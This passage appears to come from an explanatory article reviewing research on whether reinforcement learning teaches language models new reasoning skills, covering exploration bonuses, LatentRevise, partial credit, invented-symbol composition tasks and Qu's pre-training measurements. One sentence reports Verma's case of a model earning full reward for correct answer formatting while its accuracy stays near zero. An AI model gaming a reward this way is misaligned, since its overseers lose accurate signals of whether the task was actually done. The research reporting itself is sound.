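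Novelty bonuses can reward some failed attempts more than others, because some are more unusual. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) measures novelty using the network's internal representation of each answer, much as the Atari agents used learned features of the screen. On AIME 2024, a model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a GRPO-trained model did in 256. This shows that the bonus can make search more efficient, but it is weaker evidence that the bonus helps with problems neither model can solve, since most unusual answers are also wrong.

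Guo and colleagues' method, LatentRevise, also uses the correct answer, which the checker already has. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. LatentRevise takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts these numbers to make the correct answer more likely and the original ending less likely. It keeps each adjusted list within mixtures of the lists for real tokens, which makes it harder to hide the answer in a meaningless code. The model then writes a new ending, and the method turns the adjusted numbers back into tokens. It uses the repaired attempt for training only if the new ending reaches the correct answer.

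When Guo and colleagues trained on the never-solved problems alone, GRPO with repaired attempts raised average pass@32 from the base model's 46.7% to 53.5% for the smaller model, and from 64.4% to 65.1% for the larger. The benefit was clear only for the smaller one. Imitating the repaired attempts without reward training gave 50.5% and 64.5%. For the smaller model, imitation alone thus produced more than half the gain of GRPO with repaired attempts, while GRPO without them scored below the base model. The method checks only the final answer, so some repaired attempts may reach it through bad reasoning.

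### Partial credit and sudden learning

DELTA, a 2025 study led by Yiyou Sun, tested models on families of invented programming problems, including some that the starting model never solved in many attempts. After a long period of near-zero reward, the model's success rate suddenly rose until it solved nearly all the problems in a family.

The researchers used partial credit as the intermediate signal during a warm-up stage. They rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed, so two failed programs could earn different scores. They later required a program to pass every test, and by then the model occasionally produced complete solutions.

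A score can rise this suddenly without the model suddenly discovering a new method. In the earlier one-parameter example, the success rate follows the same equation throughout, yet it stays below one in ten for about 99% of the time it takes to climb from one in 1,024 to one half. The shape of DELTA's curve therefore cannot show whether the model found a new method when its score rose or had already been using it occasionally for some time.

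Partial credit does not always lead to full solutions. In the Q experiment, every run with reward gave credit for each test passed. Without examples, 89.1% of the model's programs were valid Q and they passed 27.3% of the tests on average, but only 5.0% passed them all. With examples, fewer programs were valid (80.9%), but five times as many passed every test. Verma describes a more extreme case, in which a model earns the full reward for putting its answer in the right format while its accuracy stays near zero.

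*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* reports a similar failure on a task of finding a path through a graph. Rewards for intermediate steps, incentives for diversity and better ways of assigning credit all failed when the base model never produced a correct answer. Methods that score a step by the model's chance of finishing from there struggle here because that chance is also close to zero. DELTA's tests, by contrast, could still give credit to a program that the model never completed. Mixing easier examples into the training set worked on the graph task, without a teacher or any change to the algorithm.

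## Invented symbol tasks: can reward build new skills from old ones?

In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung fruit out of reach of captive chimpanzees, and some of them moved a box underneath and climbed on it. Robert Epstein and colleagues gave pigeons a version of this problem in *"Insight" in the Pigeon* (1984). They used food to teach the birds two separate skills. One was pushing a small box towards a green spot, wherever in the chamber the spot appeared. The other was climbing onto a box that already stood under a toy banana and pecking the banana. The birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana earned nothing.

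For the test, the researchers removed the green spot, hung the banana out of reach and put the box somewhere else. The pigeons looked back and forth between the banana and the box, then pushed the box towards the banana, stopped beneath it, climbed up and pecked. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck but not to push failed. Those that had learned to push, but not in any particular direction, pushed the box about aimlessly.

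The successful birds had never earned food for the whole sequence, so reward for the parts was enough to produce the first complete solution. Pushing the box under the banana may have prompted the next step, because it recreated the setup in which they had learned to climb.

The researchers could draw this conclusion because they knew which skills each bird had learned. Nobody knows this about an ordinary language model, and a mathematics problem that looks new may closely resemble something in its training text. Some researchers therefore create tasks with made-up symbols and rules. They first teach the model the individual skills, then test whether reward can teach it to combine them.

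### Functions with meaningless names

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small programs that each change a string of characters, with names that don't reveal what they do. The program func_16 removes adjacent duplicate characters, so "aab" becomes "ab". The program func_15 puts marks around every character. Applying func_16 to "aab" and then func_15 gives «a»«b». Applying func_15 first gives «a»«a»«b», because the marks separate the two a's before func_16 runs. The model has to work out the inner function's result first and then apply the outer function to it.

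In the first stage of training, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model solved single-function problems with the definitions in view. The researchers kept its correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the questions and trained the model on the result, so that it had to remember what each function does. Training a model on its own correct solutions is called rejection fine-tuning. In the second stage, the problems gave only the functions' names, and the researchers used GRPO to reward correct answers. The tests used functions left out of this second stage, so the model had never practised combining them.

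When the second stage rewarded only single functions, the model reached about 90% accuracy on them. If it had applied two in a row with that reliability, it would have solved about 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%, and almost no chains of three. Errors on single functions were therefore not the main obstacle.

After reward training on pairs, by contrast, the model solved 64% of new pairs, 27% of chains of three and around 15% of chains of four, although this training had included nothing longer than a pair. Yuan and colleagues also had a stronger model classify the mistakes on chains of three. Before the reward training, more than half of all answers contained no attempt to combine the functions, for example working out only one of them. Afterwards such answers disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a function.

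The skill also carried over to Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reward training on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and reward training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had not learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

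Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs worked much worse. After several rounds, the model solved only 15% of new pairs and never more than 2.6% of chains of three.

The first successes came from the starting model, which already solved some pairs and solved many more with hundreds of attempts. Longer chains provide better evidence of a new ability. On chains of five, the reward-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from about four percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics tests, where the starting model overtook the reward-trained model as the number of attempts increased.

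### A language of 20 letters

A Llama model was trained on a lot of computer code, including functions inside other functions, so it may already have been exposed to the general idea of combining them. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) removed this uncertainty in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small transformer from scratch on an invented language.

The language has 20 letters. Each letter can expand into one of up to three strings, and no two letters share a string. Three of the rules are

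a → qs, q → nd, s → iq

The model can also apply a rule backwards, which contracts a string into a single letter. Its task is to contract a whole word to a target letter. To reduce "ndiq" to "a", it can write:

1. ndiq → qiq, contracting nd to q
2. qiq → qs, contracting iq to s
3. qs → a

After the first step, the model could save a step by writing qiq → a, which does the last two steps at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro. Alternatively, the model could save a step by starting with ndiq → qs, a "parallel" move that contracts nd and iq together. Writing ndiq → ns would be invalid, because no series of contractions turns diq into s.

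Pre-training used random chains of single expansions and contractions with no goal, and no macros or parallel moves. GRPO then gave a reward of 1 to any attempt that had the right format and ended with the target letter. The reward did not depend on the moves in between, so an attempt that went from ndiq to ns to a would have earned full reward. The researchers checked every move separately when they analysed the results.

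They set the difficulty by limiting each attempt to 256 tokens. At level 1, a solution that uses one rule at a time just fits. Each higher level needs one more step than the level before, so level 5 needs four steps too many. With 1,024 attempts at each of 80 test problems, the pre-trained model solved 17.5%:

| Level | Steps over the limit | Problems solved within 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 of 16 |
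| 2 | 1 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 of 16 |

After reward training on levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The pre-trained model had failed all 16,384 attempts at each of these levels, so its average success rate was probably below about one in 5,500.

At first, reward made the model better at applying single rules. The model began to use more macros after about 5,000 rounds of training, and they became more common than single-rule moves at about 12,500. Parallel moves became common later still. The model found new macros throughout training, but by the end most of the macros it used were ones it had found earlier. Macros resemble the options of hierarchical reinforcement learning, except that nobody gave the model a separate set of skills or a controller to choose among them.

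The first macros must have appeared by chance, and the table contains a hint of this. No single-rule solution fits within the limit above level 1, so the pre-trained model's four successes at levels 2 and 3 must have included shortcuts, valid or not. During training, the sampling procedure chose each token from the model's five most likely, so every token of a new macro had to be in that top five when the macro first appeared.

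### Why copying successes fell behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same problems using rejection fine-tuning. It improved faster at the start but soon levelled off, while the GRPO model kept improving. The second copy also tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

The difference comes from what each method does with failures. Suppose a group of G attempts contains n successes. A certain move appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Leaving aside some technical details, GRPO makes the move more likely if

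k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Each group in this experiment had four attempts. If two succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures, the result is 1/2 − 2/2 = −1/2, so GRPO discourages the shortcut. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and imitates the whole of each successful attempt, including the invalid move.

Karpathy complained that reward also strengthens the wrong turns in a successful attempt. Comparing successes with failures partly corrects this, because a wrong turn usually appears in failures too. With unlimited attempts and very small updates, training only on successes would at first move the model in the same direction as comparing them with failures. In practice the two methods diverge because each update uses only a few attempts. This may also explain why rejection fine-tuning did poorly on Yuan and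 colleagues' string functions.

### Practice at taking several steps in a row

Pre-training on the single rules was not always enough for macros to develop. In the main experiment, the program that generated the training text gave contractions four times their normal weight. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, this raised the chance of a contraction from one in four to four in seven. It also made consecutive contractions more likely.

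When Abdulsalam and colleagues gave contractions no extra weight, macros and parallel moves never became reliably established. They then generated text with as many contractions as a weight of two would produce, but fewer in a row. A model trained on this text did about as badly as one trained with no extra weight. The model evidently needed to see contractions in a row before reward could teach it to compress them.

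The researchers repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, using circuits that combine zeros and ones. The operation ⊕ gives 1 only if its two inputs differ, so Y ⊕ Y is always 0 and X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) equals X. A model that removes one operation at a time needs two lines to simplify this expression to X, while a macro needs one. The researchers replaced the operations with unfamiliar symbols, taught the model to remove operations one at a time, and limited each attempt to 128 tokens.

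This model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, but few of the longer ones even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with 16 attempts, and every step in these solutions was valid. It correctly applied the macro above in all 20 test circuits where it was useful, each time with different variables. In seven of nine circuits, it also applied a related rule that its training had never demonstrated or required, X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X (∨ means "or"). It never used a less similar rule, (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X (∧ means "and"), in any of the 11 circuits that allowed it.

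These results are strong evidence that reward can build a procedure that the starting model almost never produces. Here, reward taught Qwen a shorter way to use rules it already knew. But much of the difficulty came from the token limit, and with more tokens the starting model could probably have solved many of the longer circuits one operation at a time.

### Experiments that found little or no new combination

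Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, reached a more sceptical conclusion. Their problems use arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10, disguised as symbols such as "e7". Results wrap round at 11, so 9 + 4 gives 2. In some problems the model is given the starting number and must apply a list of operations. In others it is given the result and must find the starting number.

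The researchers taught a small Qwen model one or both of two methods. The forward method follows the operations in order, which is easy when the starting number is known and otherwise means setting up an equation. The backward method undoes the operations one at a time, which is easy when the result is known. The model learned these on problems with two to five operations, and GRPO then trained it on problems with six to nine. The table gives its accuracy on the longer problems before and after GRPO:

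| Method taught | Starting number known | Starting number unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

The model that could use both methods had been choosing between them at random, and it quickly learned which to use for each kind of problem. Reward also made the backward method much more reliable. But neither of the models that could use only one method discovered the other.

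In another experiment, each problem had several parts, and the answer to one part became a number in the next. If the model had seen worked examples with two parts, GRPO substantially improved its results on problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, GRPO brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this finding is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues.

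The two experiments began reward training at different levels of difficulty, which may matter a great deal. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, the easiest combinations, which their model could sometimes solve. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with problems of at least three parts, so their experiment does not show whether the model could have learned from two-part problems through reward alone.

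Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, found that skills learned separately transferred poorly to problems that combine them. In one case they rewarded a Qwen model for finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and for finding the roots of polynomials, then tested it on the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Reward training often improved the separate skills greatly, in one case by nearly 70 percentage points. Scores on combined problems mostly rose by about six points or less, and the score on the polynomial problem did not rise. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points, but the gains shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

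Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded combining skills. Their own training on single functions did not either, and it also failed to transfer. Sun and colleagues also designed the combined problems to require more than applying one skill after the other, so a model could master both skills and still lack something it needed. On another set of problems that required an unfamiliar method, the trained model's accuracy usually stayed close to zero.

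### When practising the parts is enough

Rewarding a model for single steps can sometimes improve its performance on whole chains of steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, invented four systems of symbols, each with a rule for combining two elements. In one, each element is a group of three letters, and the model combines two elements by adding the alphabet positions of their corresponding letters, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. GRPO training rewarded only single combinations, while the tests required two to five in a row.

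The starting models had failed some of these longer problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a success rate of at least one in eight, and the average success rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. As in the ten-step arithmetic example, making each step more reliable made the whole chain much more likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues found that a model's success rate on whole problems closely followed the product of its success rates on the steps.

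This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned single functions almost perfectly but still failed on pairs. The models probably lacked different things. Wang and colleagues' models apparently knew how to carry a result from one step to the next, and making each step more reliable was enough for them to complete the sequence. Yuan and colleagues' model often ignored one of the two functions. Its first stage of training may have encouraged this, because every problem contained just one function.

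Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined combinations in Countdown through the form of the model's solutions. They removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. GRPO training on the remaining patterns still taught a small Qwen model to use the removed ones. The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it very rarely did so for puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times as many attempts as in training, so the model had apparently learned when to use a familiar form.

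Some combinations were harder than others of the same length. With division as the main operation, the smallest model was right 88% of the time when it used expressions that divide one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when it used expressions such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). Park and colleagues suggest that the latter are difficult because the model has to commit to the first division before working out the complicated part that follows.

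*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for a model to combine them. It recommends prioritizing multi-step tasks that a program can check.

### Two measurements before training begins

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes that the conflicting results come from models with different starting points. Qu suggests measuring two things before reward training. The first is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. The second is how reliably it performs each part when told exactly what to do, with the score set by the weakest part. A model that performs every part reliably but almost never produces a complete solution may never earn the reward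 that would teach it to combine them.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 58214 gives 82145, then 12145. Each test problem required two to four operations, including at least one of each kind, and a program checked every intermediate string.

Three small models learned either F alone or both operations from examples. Some copies then studied 100 or 300 examples that combined F and G. All of them received the same GRPO training. The table gives the share of 150 new problems that each model solved in a single attempt, before and after GRPO, with the final figures averaged over three runs:

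| Training before GRPO | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

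In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly, but before GRPO none solved any test problem in 64 attempts. The two Qwen models learned nothing from GRPO, while Gemma reached 47.6%. Looking for the reason afterwards, Qu found that Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before training. Those rare successes apparently gave the reward something to strengthen.

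Gemma's final score with 64 attempts was only slightly higher, at 50.0%. Either the trained models solved about half the problems almost every time and the rest almost never, or some of the three runs succeeded and others failed. The second explanation would fit if training depends on a few lucky early successes.

### Which results this explains

Qu's first measure fits the experiment with string functions well, because Yuan and colleagues' starting model could solve some pairs, so rewarding pairs gave it something to learn from. The measure also fits the invented language, because the pre-trained model solved half the level 1 problems within 64 attempts. Reward was therefore available from the start, and shortcuts could become more common as training continued.

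The results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues fit only with a qualification. Each answer in their tasks is one of 11 symbols, so a guess is right about 9% of the time, and guessing would produce at least one correct answer in more than half of the groups of eight. The models that knew one method scored about 11% on the problems that did not suit it, which is close to guessing, so they earned some reward, but probably by luck. For reward to teach a new combination, the model must sometimes reach the answer by a method worth repeating. Qu's program ensured this by checking every step, and Qu recommends reading a sample of successful solutions when such checks are impossible.

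The measure explains less about training that rewards only the parts. Wang and colleagues found substantial gains on whole chains, Sun and colleagues found small ones, and Yuan and colleagues found almost none. None of these models earned reward for a combination during that training, so the differences must have another cause. A plausible cause is how well the model could already link one step to the next, and the effect of seeing contractions in sequence is consistent with this. Qu suggests studying this ability in future work.

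The measure also doesn't explain why imitation worked so differently in different experiments. Yuan and colleagues' model learned little from imitating the successful pairs it had produced. In Qu's experiment, 100 examples of combinations raised Gemma's score from 0 to 54.8% before any reward training. The tests may account for some of this difference, because Qu tested new strings with the same two operations, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested functions that the model had never practised combining.

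The outcome is also hard to predict. Gemma failed all 9,600 attempts at the test problems before GRPO, which would have suggested that reward could not help. Its rare successes appeared only among the 128,000 attempts at the training problems. A useful forecast may therefore need about as many attempts as training does, on the same problems.

Qu's second measure, skill at the separate parts, has weaker support. The models that learned only F and then studied 300 combinations almost always failed when they had to perform G alone. But they used G correctly in some complete solutions, and GRPO raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. The separate test had missed a skill they could use in context. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that measuring the parts improves on predictions from complete solutions alone.
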